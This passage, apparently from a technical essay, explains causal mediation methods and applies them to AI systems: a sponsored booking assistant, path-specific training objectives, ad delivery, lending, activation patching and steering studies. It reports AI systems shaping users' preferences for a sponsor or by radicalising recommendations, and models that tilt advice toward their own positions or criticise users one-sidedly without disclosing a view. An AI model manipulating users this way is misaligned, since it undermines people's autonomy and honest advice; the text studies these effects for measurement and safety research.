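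There are two problems with relying on the estimates. One is that the data may not support them. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that the conditions for identifying path-specific effects fail in a census-income dataset that several studies had used, including Nabi and Shpitser's. The other is that an average effect of zero along a forbidden route can conceal a great deal. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, describe a population of two equal groups in which a treatment leaves every individual's outcome unchanged:

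| | No treatment | Direct route only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If 1 is the good outcome, the direct route harms everyone in group 1 and the indirect route harms everyone in group 2. But the average outcome is 0.5 in every column, so the direct, indirect and total effects are all zero. An auditor who saw only the averages could conclude only that the direct route harms between zero and half of the population. Yan and colleagues develop bounds like these, and data on individuals' characteristics can narrow them.

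### Preferences that the system has shaped

The profile on the booking site only records what a user likes. The assistant may also change what the user likes, for example by talking a thrifty user into a comfortable flight. Using the user's preferences from before the conversation excludes such changes from the measure, but it also excludes changes made for good reasons, such as learning that the cheapest flight leaves at five in the morning.

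A method for training AI systems offers a better standard. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's preferences are their main example. A designer could hardly write down which preferences people ought to have, so the aim is to remove the system's incentive to change them. In training, the system gets credit only for the effect of its actions along routes that avoid the delicate part. If a is the action, ā a default action, Z the user's preferences and U the reward, then

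ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z(a))]

path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The second line has the same form as E[Y(1, M(0))]. The action has its full effect on everything else, while the preferences stay as they would have been under the default.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. By default, the system shows a plain list of flights with times and prices and recommends the cheapest suitable one. In the alternative, it gives a sales pitch for comfort and then recommends the sponsor's flight. After the plain list, 20% of users want comfort, including those who have noticed the five o'clock departure, compared with 80% after the pitch.

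| | Satisfied, if the user wants a low fare | Satisfied, if the user wants comfort | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, cheapest flight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pitch, sponsor's flight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The ordinary score for the pitch is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, so training on satisfaction would favour it. The path-specific score uses the preferences that users would have had after the plain list, which gives the pitch 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, less than the plain list scores. Without retraining anything, an auditor can use the same figures to split the pitch's 0.04 gain in satisfaction into a loss of 0.32 from serving users' default preferences worse and a gain of 0.36 from changing those preferences. On this measure, the assistant is serving a preference it produced rather than the one users would otherwise have had.

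Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated news recommender, in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw and the system earned a reward for each click. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence users' loyalty to the service. They tried three ways of setting the default preferences: freezing them at their current values, applying a rule for how they normally evolve, and simulating them under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when every recommendation was random.

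That remaining drift is the main objection to the method. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, point out that a system with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect, and the researchers whose framework they criticised agreed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting articles are also radicalising. A recommender that only tried to match the user's present interests would still radicalise them. The method is therefore safe only where preferences are stable, meaning that undirected influence does them little harm, and stability is hard to prove.

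Penalising every change in users' preferences would deal with side effects, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain that it would also give the system a reason to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason either to change preferences or to prevent them from changing, so it also does nothing to break up an echo chamber.

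The answer also depends on the default. Suppose the site's home page already promotes comfort so heavily that 80% of users would want it after seeing the plain list. The path-specific score of the cheapest flight falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, below the pitch's 0.78, so the objective now favours the pitch. An operator that chooses the default can therefore make the effects of its own earlier influence count as the user's natural preferences.

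Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would say that no default avoids this problem. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly through their tools, their surroundings and the questions researchers ask them. Some shaping of preferences is also legitimate, as in moral education or campaigns against smoking. They would replace the search for an untouched preference with rules about which influences are acceptable, such as those people endorse on reflection. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have found what a user "really" wants. It is less damaging to a comparison with a stated default, which needs only a defensible alternative, such as the plain list.

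Repeated use adds a difficulty, because what a user reads today affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes. To credit one effect and not the other, the analyst must give today's reading two values at once, so the recanting witness problem arises again. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot recover path-specific effects over more than one step, so they rely on simulators, which can be designed to satisfy further assumptions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal model of longer interactions in which the system's actions can change the standard by which people judge it, and shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to whole populations. An assistant can make its users more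 alike if it keeps using behaviour that its own advice has shaped to update its estimate of what each user wants. A default for one user would then have to specify what the assistant had been telling everyone else.

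## Effects defined by experiments that can be run

Natural effects depend on Y(1, M(0)), the recommendation with the sponsor's line but the no-deal list, which we never observe in an ordinary experiment. Statisticians have therefore defined other effects that a feasible experiment could measure. Some of these measure something slightly different from the natural effects, and their values can be very different.

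### Drawing the list position at random

To find Y(1, M(0)), the analyst has to know where the ranking program would have put the flight in this particular conversation without a deal. An interventional effect requires only how often the flight would have come first, which on the original booking site is 20% of the time. The experimenter switches on the sponsor's line and puts the flight first in a randomly chosen 20% of conversations. If G(s) is a position drawn at random from the distribution of M(s), among conversations with the same recorded features C, then

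interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012; first published in 2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, defined direct and indirect effects through interventions of this kind. They compare this to standardising death rates, where statisticians apply one age distribution to two towns so that age differences cannot explain the difference in death rates. Here the experimenter applies one distribution of list positions to conversations with and without the sponsor's line. According to Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins gave the version above in 2014, and it has since become popular.

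On the original site, the interventional effects are 0.16 and 0.30, the same as the natural effects. On the site where legroom influences both the no-deal list and the assistant's response to a deal, the natural effects are 0.18 and 0.28, but the interventional effects are still 0.16 and 0.30. The random draw breaks the link between legroom and the list, so the mediation formula gives the interventional effects correctly without the cross-world condition.

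Interventional effects also remain measurable when the deal changes users' profiles, which both the ranking program and the assistant read. Every experiment gave the same results on the steady and flipping sites. A randomly drawn list matches the profile half the time on both sites, with or without a deal, so the interventional indirect effect is zero on both. The natural indirect effect is zero on the steady site but 1 on the flipping site, where every user would lose the recommendation if given their no-deal list. The interventional effect is measurable because it doesn't depend on how users' profiles with the deal are paired with their profiles without it. The natural indirect effect on the flipping site comes entirely from that pairing.

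Because of the random draw, the two interventional effects add up to E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))], which may differ from the total effect. With a deal, for example, every user on these sites gets the recommendation, but only half would get it if the site drew list positions at random.

### Randomising the mediator as well

One experiment is not enough to estimate these effects, because if the experimenter sets every list position by coin toss, nobody can see how the deal would have changed those positions. The parallel design, which Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed in 2013, solves this by running two experiments side by side.

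In one, the experimenter randomises the deal and leaves the ranking program alone. This shows that the flight comes first in 20% of conversations without a deal and 70% with one. In the other, the experimenter randomises both the deal and the list position, which gives the recommendation rate for each of the four combinations. The analyst then weights the rates from the second experiment by the frequencies from the first:

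E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)

Randomising the list position removes ordinary confounding. On the site whose logs omitted departure times, the formula gave a direct effect of −0.114 and an indirect effect of +0.114, although both true effects were zero. In a parallel design, morning travellers would make up half of each of the four groups, so the recommendation rate would be 0.5 in every group and both estimates would be zero.

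The design still measures interventional effects, not natural ones. Miles proves that the two kinds of indirect effect are equal if the treatment and the mediator do not interact, on average, within groups that share the same C and M(0), but on the booking site they do interact. The experimenter also has to move the flight in a way that looks normal to the assistant. If paid flights carry a "promoted" badge, for instance, the moved flight needs the same badge.

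### An indirect effect that nobody experiences

Miles proposes two tests for a measure of an indirect effect. The measure should be zero if the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. If there are such effects and they all run in the same direction, the measure should have the same sign as they do. The natural indirect effect passes both tests, but the interventional indirect effect can fail both unless further assumptions hold.

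Suppose half of a site's users ask the assistant to compare fares, and the other half ask for the first suitable flight on the list. The site sells first place only on the lists for users who compare fares, to protect those who take the first suitable flight.

| | Compares fares | Takes the first result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first without a deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed first with a deal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
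| Recommended with a deal, when lower down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended with a deal, when first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The deal moves the flight up only when the assistant ignores the order, and the order matters only on lists that the deal leaves alone. Nobody gets the sponsor's flight because of the deal. But an experimenter who draws positions without regard to the type of user would give half of the deal's first places to people who take the first result:

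E[Y(1, G(1))] = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

E[Y(1, G(0))] = 0

The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, although the sponsorship changed no recommendation through the list. In Miles's own counterexamples, the error can get arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

Recording what the user asked for would solve the problem here, because drawing positions separately for each type of user gives an effect of zero. This would not work if the deal changed the characteristic that distinguishes the types, as it changed the profiles. In one of Miles's examples, drawing separately for each value of such a variable raises the largest possible error from a quarter to a half.

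Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who expected such a false alarm only in "extremely unusual settings", because the treatment would have to change the mediator for some people while the mediator affected the outcome only for others. This is reassuring for most medical treatments, but less so for software, where a designer can produce this pattern with one rule, as the site above did.

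The interventional indirect effect can have the wrong sign even when the two sets partly overlap. Suppose that for 10% of users, the deal moves the flight to the top of the list, which gets it recommended. For another 45%, the deal moves the flight down from the top, but the order doesn't affect the recommendation. For the remaining 45%, being at the top would get the flight recommended, but the deal doesn't change the order. Every effect through the list favours the sponsor, and the natural indirect effect is +0.10. The interventional indirect effect is (0.10 − 0.45) × (0.10 + 0.45), or about −0.19.

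Miles acknowledges that interventional effects can be used to answer a question about policy. In the table above, 0.25 is what the sponsor would gain if the site gave out the same number of first places by lottery. That would matter to an operator considering such a lottery, but it is not evidence that the present deal works through the list. Miles makes the same point with data on HIV patients in Nigeria. The treatment was a choice between two drug combinations, and the mediator was how regularly patients took their pills. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the risk that treatment would fail to suppress the virus. Without further assumptions, even an exact figure would not show that a change in pill-taking had affected any patient.

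### Splitting the treatment into parts

An experimenter who can take the treatment apart does not need random lists. The standard example is the nicotine-free cigarette, which Pearl imagined. Robins and Richardson extended it by treating the nicotine, N, and the other components, O, as separate treatments. As *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) recounts, they showed that, under the assumptions described earlier,

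E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(N = 0, O = 1)]

The right-hand side is the average outcome in a group of people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial could observe. Effects defined this way are called separable effects. Simple counting in ordinary records cannot give the right-hand side, because every ordinary smoker gets both components. The same is true of surgery and anaesthesia, the paper's own subject.

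On the booking site, N is the sponsor field in the ranking program and O is the sponsor's line in the system prompt. An engineer can toss one coin for the field and another for the line. The four groups would have recommendation rates of 0.16, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.62, the same figures as in the earlier table, but each would now be an average over conversations that took place. The engineer would also measure the extra 0.15 that appears only when the deal changes both the list and the prompt.

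This experiment gives the natural effects even where the random draw does not. On the legroom site, conversations with the line but not the field would produce a rate of 0.34, because the ranking program would sort each list as it would without a deal, taking account of legroom. The formula gives 0.32, and the difference would show that the cross-world condition fails, which no experiment on the undivided deal could do. On the site with the two kinds of user, removing the sponsor field would change no recommendations, so the experiment would correctly give an indirect effect of zero.

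The experimenter also does not have to set the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that their theory never refers to Y(s, m) and requires only that N, O and interventions on them be meaningful. This is useful when the mediator is hard to set to a chosen value, as with an assistant's impression of the user's budget.

The method depends on each component acting only through its own route. In medicine, a placebo separates a drug's chemical effect from the effect of believing you are being treated, because all the tablets look the same. But Didelez and colleagues note that patients can sometimes tell which tablet they got from a noticeable side effect. A "promoted" badge would cause a similar problem on the booking site, by letting the sponsor field influence the assistant directly as well as through the order of the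 list. The reverse problem could arise if the assistant writes its own search requests, because the sponsor's line could then change the list. An engineer could check for this by leaving the field off and comparing list positions with and without the line.

Some routes still cannot be separated. The engineer could treat the banners that alter users' profiles as a third component and switch them on and off, but that would turn both profile routes on or off together.

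### A hidden label in a Meta advertisement

Outsiders cannot usually switch off part of a company's system, but an advertiser controls some of what a platform's algorithm receives. *Algorithm or Creative* (Pal and Susarla, 2026) used this control to study ad delivery on Meta. When an advertiser compares two ads there, the delivery algorithm chooses an audience for each, so one ad may do better because of its wording or because different people saw it. The study ran three versions of an ad in the Facebook news feed. The control version had no reference to women. The second was pixel-identical to the control, but its hidden metadata contained a text fragment aimed at women. The third had the same fragment in its metadata and also showed users the words "Women applicants encouraged."

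| | Metadata | Visible text | Impressions | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | Generic | Generic | 33,621 | 34.49% |
| Arm 2 | Aimed at women | Generic | 33,554 | 36.56% |
| Arm 3 | Aimed at women | Aimed at women | 33,860 | 35.86% |

An impression is one showing of the ad to one user. All three arms had the same budget, schedule, image format and target audience. The difference between arms 1 and 2 estimates the effect of the algorithm's response to the metadata, and the difference between arms 2 and 3 estimates the effect of the visible text.

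| | Effect on female share, in percentage points | Standard error | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's response | +2.07 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| Visible text | −0.68 | 2.12 | 0.74 |
| Total | +1.39 | 2.19 | 0.71 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The abstract nonetheless reports that the algorithm "raises" the female share and accounts for about three-quarters of the shift. That fraction is 2.07 divided by the sum of 2.07 and 0.68, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. A rough 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's effect runs from −1.5 to +5.7 points. The body of the paper does state that the sample was too small to detect a shift of two points.

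The pilot collected a hundred thousand impressions but lasted only seven days, and the female share varied a lot between days and times of day. This made the standard error five times the 0.37 it would have been if the impressions had been independent. With a standard error of 0.37, the algorithm's effect would have been unmistakable. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need about six times as much data, or six weeks at this rate, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size. A repetition with lower bids produced estimates of −0.83 for the algorithm and +4.08 for the text, but these came from only about 1,600 impressions and had standard errors of around 8 points.

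The design is promising. Pal and Susarla tested it on a simulated ad auction in which the algorithm's response shifted delivery towards women but the visible text had no effect. They estimated the algorithm's effect at 18.45 points and the text's at −0.09, with a standard error of 0.18.

In the real campaign, the algorithm decides who will see an ad before that person reads it. If the algorithm were in the same state in arms 2 and 3 throughout, the visible text could not change the female share, and its direct effect on delivery would be exactly zero. A non-zero effect may therefore indicate contamination. Users' clicks on the ad in arm 3 may have led the algorithm to target a different audience, or the algorithm may have used the visible text as an input. In either case, the difference between arms 2 and 3 would include some of the algorithm's response. Pal and Susarla treat the estimate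 of −0.68 as evidence of such feedback, but it is too close to zero, given its standard error of 2.12, to support that conclusion.

Clicks would be a better test of the wording, since a user has to see the text before it can affect whether they click. Click rates in the three arms were 0.071%, 0.098% and 0.086%, and these differences were not significant either.

Pal and Susarla call their estimates natural effects, but their assumptions support only interventional ones. They require the algorithm's behaviour to have the same distribution in arms 2 and 3, but not that each user be treated in arm 2 as that user would have been in arm 3. They acknowledge that effects for individual cases would need the cross-world condition, so Miles's objection applies. Counting the metadata and the visible text as separable components would give case-level effects, but only if the algorithm responded to the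 metadata alone exactly as it would to the full treatment.

Their indirect effect also keeps the visible text generic, so it measures the effect of the metadata alone. On the booking site, the corresponding figure is 0.15, the effect of the deal's list without the sponsor's line, not 0.30. A fourth arm, with the visible text but ordinary metadata, would let them estimate the interaction, but it might be hard to run because the algorithm may be able to read any text that users can.

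### Mortgage decisions without an experiment

Nobody can randomise an applicant's race or, in practice, their debts, so researchers studying discrimination in lending have to estimate interventional effects from records. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) estimated them using records of 89,465 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The treatment was race, and the mediators were income, credit score, the ratio of debt to income and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The analysis adjusted for the neighbourhood's income level and racial composition. The main estimates used a random sample of 30,000 applications.

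| | Effect on refusals, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

On these figures, applicants' finances mediate about 77% of the gap, so removing direct discrimination would leave most of it in place. Both intervals exclude zero, unlike those in the Meta experiment, but they depend on much stronger assumptions because nobody assigned the treatment at random.

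Rajamanickam argues that interventional effects can be estimated even when hidden factors, such as disinvestment in a neighbourhood, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The proof does not support this. It equates the refusal rate that would result from setting people's finances to a given level with the observed refusal rate among people already at that level. The two rates are equal only if no hidden factor affects both finances and refusals among applicants of the same race and in similar neighbourhoods. Defining the effect with a random draw removes the need for the cross-world condition, but not for this one. The paper's causal graph contains such a hidden factor, so the estimates would be wrong.

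The paper also presents the 1.9 points as a lower bound on the natural direct effect, provided that worse finances never make a refusal less likely. A variation on the legroom site shows that this condition is not enough. The site meets the corresponding condition, since a first-place listing never makes a recommendation less likely. Suppose that, without a deal, the ranking program now puts the flight first on 40% of days with ordinary seats and never on days with extra legroom. The interventional direct effect is still 0.16, but the natural direct effect falls to 0.14, so the interventional effect is not a lower bound on it.

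The credit scores are another weakness, because the mortgage records don't contain them. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate if the loan was approved and from the lender's stated reasons if it was refused. The outcome therefore helped determine the recorded mediator, which could exaggerate the effect that runs through finances. According to a sensitivity analysis, a hidden factor could account for the whole direct effect if it were associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68.

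The study does not examine the decisions of any particular AI system, although its subtitle refers to "AI-driven credit decisions". A lender that used such a system could run a better test by resubmitting altered applications to it. This would adapt a hiring study described by Didelez and colleagues, in which experimenters change the sex stated on applicants' CVs. If the lender changed every application to show a white applicant, including any details that reveal race, the remaining gap between Black and white applicants would come from their finances and whatever else differed between them. Comparing the system's decisions on each Black applicant's original and altered applications would show how much it responded to race itself.

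## Intervening inside a language model

Resubmitting an altered application works with software because the first submission doesn't change the program, but a first test can change a patient. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, explained that measuring a drug's natural direct effect would mean testing the same people twice, with and without the drug.

Answering a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, so researchers can test the same model twice. They can run the prompt without the sponsor's line, store a value from the middle of the computation, and then run the prompt with the line while holding that value at its stored level. This measures Y(1, M(0)) directly, so they don't need the cross-world condition to infer it.

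So far, the booking site's mediator has been the order of the list, which is outside the model. By rerunning the model, we can also examine what happens within the arrow S → Y, which stood for everything the model does with the sponsor's line.

### Patching an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a component that produces one of these numbers. An attention head is a larger component that carries information from one token to another.

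Activation patching treats one component of the model as the mediator. Suppose M is the output of one attention head, and Y is the probability that the next word is the sponsor's name. The baseline prompt replaces the sponsor's line with a neutral line of the same length, so that the tokens in the two prompts align.

1. Run the baseline prompt. Store the head's activation, M(0), and record the probability, Y(0, M(0)).
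2. Run the prompt with the sponsor's line and record Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the sponsored prompt again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its activation with the stored M(0) and let the later layers continue from there. The result is Y(1, M(0)).

The natural direct effect is the step 3 result minus the step 1 result, and the natural indirect effect through this head is the step 2 result minus the step 3 result. Repeating the procedure for every head shows which heads the line's influence passes through. Inserting M(1) into the baseline run instead gives Pearl's version of the indirect effect.

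Even a recanting witness is manageable inside a model. On the booking site, nobody could know the same user's profile both with and without the deal. In a model, researchers can record both values and use a variant called path patching to send one along some routes and the other along the rest.

### What to do about chance

Computing the probability of the next word involves rounding but no chance. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, repeated their runs in a different order and with a different batch size, and the results changed by tiny amounts. Many of the effects in their comparison group were also tiny, and 157 of 268 were too small to exceed the margin they had set.

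A whole reply involves chance, but averaging over many replies is enough to estimate average effects. Finding out what one particular user would have read without the sponsor's line requires reusing the first run's random numbers in the second. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this. The software adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The researcher stores the random numbers, changes the prompt, and runs the model again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used this technique to generate versions of students' writing that would earn a different mark but otherwise stay close to the original. If nobody stored the numbers, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual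 Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer values that would have produced the observed text.

Reusing the random numbers affects what we can conclude about individual users. Suppose the assistant chooses between two flights, and the sponsor's line raises the probability of recommending the sponsor's flight from 0.3 to 0.6. With the same random numbers in both runs, the line changes 30% of recommendations in the sponsor's favour and none against. With fresh numbers, 42% change in the sponsor's favour and 12% against. The average effect is 30 percentage points either way. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying the noise always favours the token the model originally produced. What a particular user would have read therefore depends on how the software draws tokens as well as on the model.

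### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They repeated this with 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. To find which neurons carried the effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but replaced the activation of one neuron, or of a group, with its value from the run with "man". To study attention heads, they used sentences about two people with different occupations, replaced "she" with "he", and measured which continuation the model then favoured.

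In the small version of GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing every neuron. The heads acted almost independently, so the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. But the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all of them were changed together. Nearly all of the neurons' effect therefore came from changing them in combination, like the effect on the booking site that appeared only when the deal changed both the list and the prompt.

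Vig and colleagues also tested a copy of the model with random weights. Its total effect was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the bias clearly came from training. The experiment could not show which of the many people who wrote the training text were responsible, or whether any of them wanted the bias.

### Redundant parts

Activation patching has since become a standard tool, but its results depend on the direction of the patch. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a well-studied task, where GPT-2 must finish a sentence like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". The outcome was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Inserting one attention head's activation from this kind of prompt into a run on a prompt with no repeated name raised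 the outcome by 2.575, the largest increase from any head. Removing the same head's contribution from the original run lowered the outcome by only 0.294. In the medium-sized GPT-2, the correlation between the two directions' rankings of the heads was just 0.15.

This is the same discrepancy that made the ranking program's share of the sponsorship effect either 65% or 33%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the discrepancy shrinks as the two prompts' activations become more alike. That explains why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, found that the attention heads' direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

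Redundancy makes the discrepancy worse. Some heads in GPT-2 act as backups for others. One had an effect of 0.05 while the main heads were working and 0.31 once the researchers had disabled them, so anyone testing it alone would have dismissed it. Disabling the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the outcome by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name when those 26 were disabled. So a component may carry a sponsor's influence whenever it is on, even if switching it off leaves that influence intact.

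Kadu and colleagues propose running all four combinations of two components, each changed and unchanged, to see whether one component's effect depends on the other. The booking site's four rates give 0.62 − 0.32 − 0.31 + 0.16 = 0.15, the joint part found earlier. For pairs of heads in the name task, the corresponding figure was typically 2.6% of the later head's own effect, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also gave small values. But these tests held the later head's output fixed, which excluded any influence the earlier head had on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each head with everything else in the model, so the two results are compatible.

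### Advice on questions with no right answer

Guessing names is a long way from serving someone's preferences. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, come much closer, by asking whether a model's advice follows the user's view or the model's own. They wrote or adapted 220 contested questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each had two opposing answers. They put the questions to six models in four ways, starting a new conversation each time:

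- *Forced choice:* the model has to pick a side. The researchers treat its pick as its own position.
- *Advocacy:* the user asks for the strongest argument for a given side.
- *Hypothetical:* the user says they have been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
- *Advice:* the same, except that the user is the one who has to decide.

Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant support for the side that the model had picked. Each question then had one score for when the user's request or stated view matched the model's pick and another for when it opposed it. The researchers combined the two:

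own influence = (score when matched + score when opposed) / 2

ask influence = (score when matched − score when opposed) / 2

If a model's replies score +3 when the user agrees with the model and −1 when the user disagrees, the own influence is 1 and the ask influence is 2. A model that always argued for its own side would have an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0, and one that always followed the user would have 0 and 4.

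When the user asked for an argument, all six models supplied it. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. Hypothetical questions produced very different results, shown here for public policy:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
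| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly adopted the user's politics, but Grok often did not. When asked about cancelling student debt, Grok began every reply with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Claude and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict, but for different reasons, since when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%. All the models pushed their own side much harder on moral questions. When the user had to make the decision personally, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, and own influence stayed about the same.

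In the hypothetical framing, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies to users who disagreed with them and 16% of replies to users who agreed. In 85% of these critical replies, the model did not present any view as its own. Claude was the exception, disclosing a view in 42% of its critical replies.

Only ask influence measures a causal effect. It is half the effect of reversing the user's stated view, which was the only thing the researchers changed. Own influence compares the model's forced choice with its advice, but the researchers did not change the model's position. For example, one question was whether to stand up while the plane is still taxiing. A model could say no in both cases because the seatbelt sign is on, without its opinion distorting the advice. To show that the model's position affects its advice, researchers would have to change that position.

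### Reading the position and changing it

The researchers could try this on the three open-weight models, Ministral, Muse and Qwen, because anyone can run them and inspect their activations. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict whether the view in the prompt matched the model's pick. On public policy, where Ministral followed its users most closely, the probe was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. A probe trained on one framing also worked on the others. Ministral was therefore computing whether it agreed with the user even when its replies gave little sign of it. But a model can hold information that it doesn't use, as the experiment on demographic groups in Mistral-7B showed.

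To test whether the models used it, Pradhan and colleagues averaged each model's activations separately for cases where it agreed with the user and cases where it disagreed. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding some multiple of it to the activations is called steering. They steered each model away from its own side at two layers, throughout the prompt and the reply. At full strength, the push was three times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement.

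On hypothetical questions, steering moved Qwen's average score from +1.29, in favour of its own side, to −1.76, against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, and steering at half strength had a smaller effect on both models. Steering only the conversations in which the model disagreed with the user made the replies follow the user more closely. Steering in a random direction at the same strength left the replies almost unchanged. When the task was to argue a given side, steering had little effect, although Qwen's own influence rose from 0.03 to 0.50.

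The intervention barely changed the replies of Muse, the model whose position the probe read least well. At full dose, about half of Ministral's replies were garbled, and the researchers excluded them. The half dose is better evidence for Ministral, since it left 96% of replies usable and shifted them the same way. Deleting the direction from the activations, instead of pushing along it, did not change the replies.

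Pradhan and colleagues take this last result as a sign that other parts of the model carry the same information. That is plausible, given the backup heads in GPT-2. But the result would look the same if the models rarely used this direction and it affected their output only when researchers intervened on it strongly. Deleting the direction together with its suspected backups would help decide between these explanations.

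The size of the push also matters here. In a conversation where the model disagrees with the user, a push of one natural gap would move a typical activation to where it would be if the model agreed, so its effect would be close to a natural indirect effect. The researchers used pushes of 1.5 and 3 gaps, so they measured something more like a controlled effect with the mediator at an extreme value. Their results are good evidence that this direction can change whose side the advice favors, but they don't show how much of the ordinary tilt passes through it.

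### Artificial states and interchangeable directions

An extreme push may put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even mild interventions can do this. Suppose a model's natural activations, reduced to two numbers, all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but a patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In real models, all three intervention methods that Grant and colleagues examined produced unnatural activations.

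The artificial state does no harm if its difference from a normal state doesn't affect the later layers. It is a more serious problem if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, because the output may then match what the researcher expected for a reason that never operates in ordinary use. Ministral's garbled replies were at least easy to notice, but if an abnormal pathway produced a fluent reply with the advice reversed, the intervention would look like a success.

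A direction that works may not be the only one. If v changes a model's output and v₀ has no effect on it, then v + v₀ works as well as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that large models have many directions like v₀. In one test, they used two methods to find a direction for positive or negative sentiment in a Llama model. The two directions pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite. Yet the resulting replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath count as negligible. The replies would also have been alike if neither direction had much effect, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the algebra is enough to show that Pradhan and colleagues may have found one of many directions that would reverse Qwen's advice,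 rather than the place where Qwen's opinion is stored.

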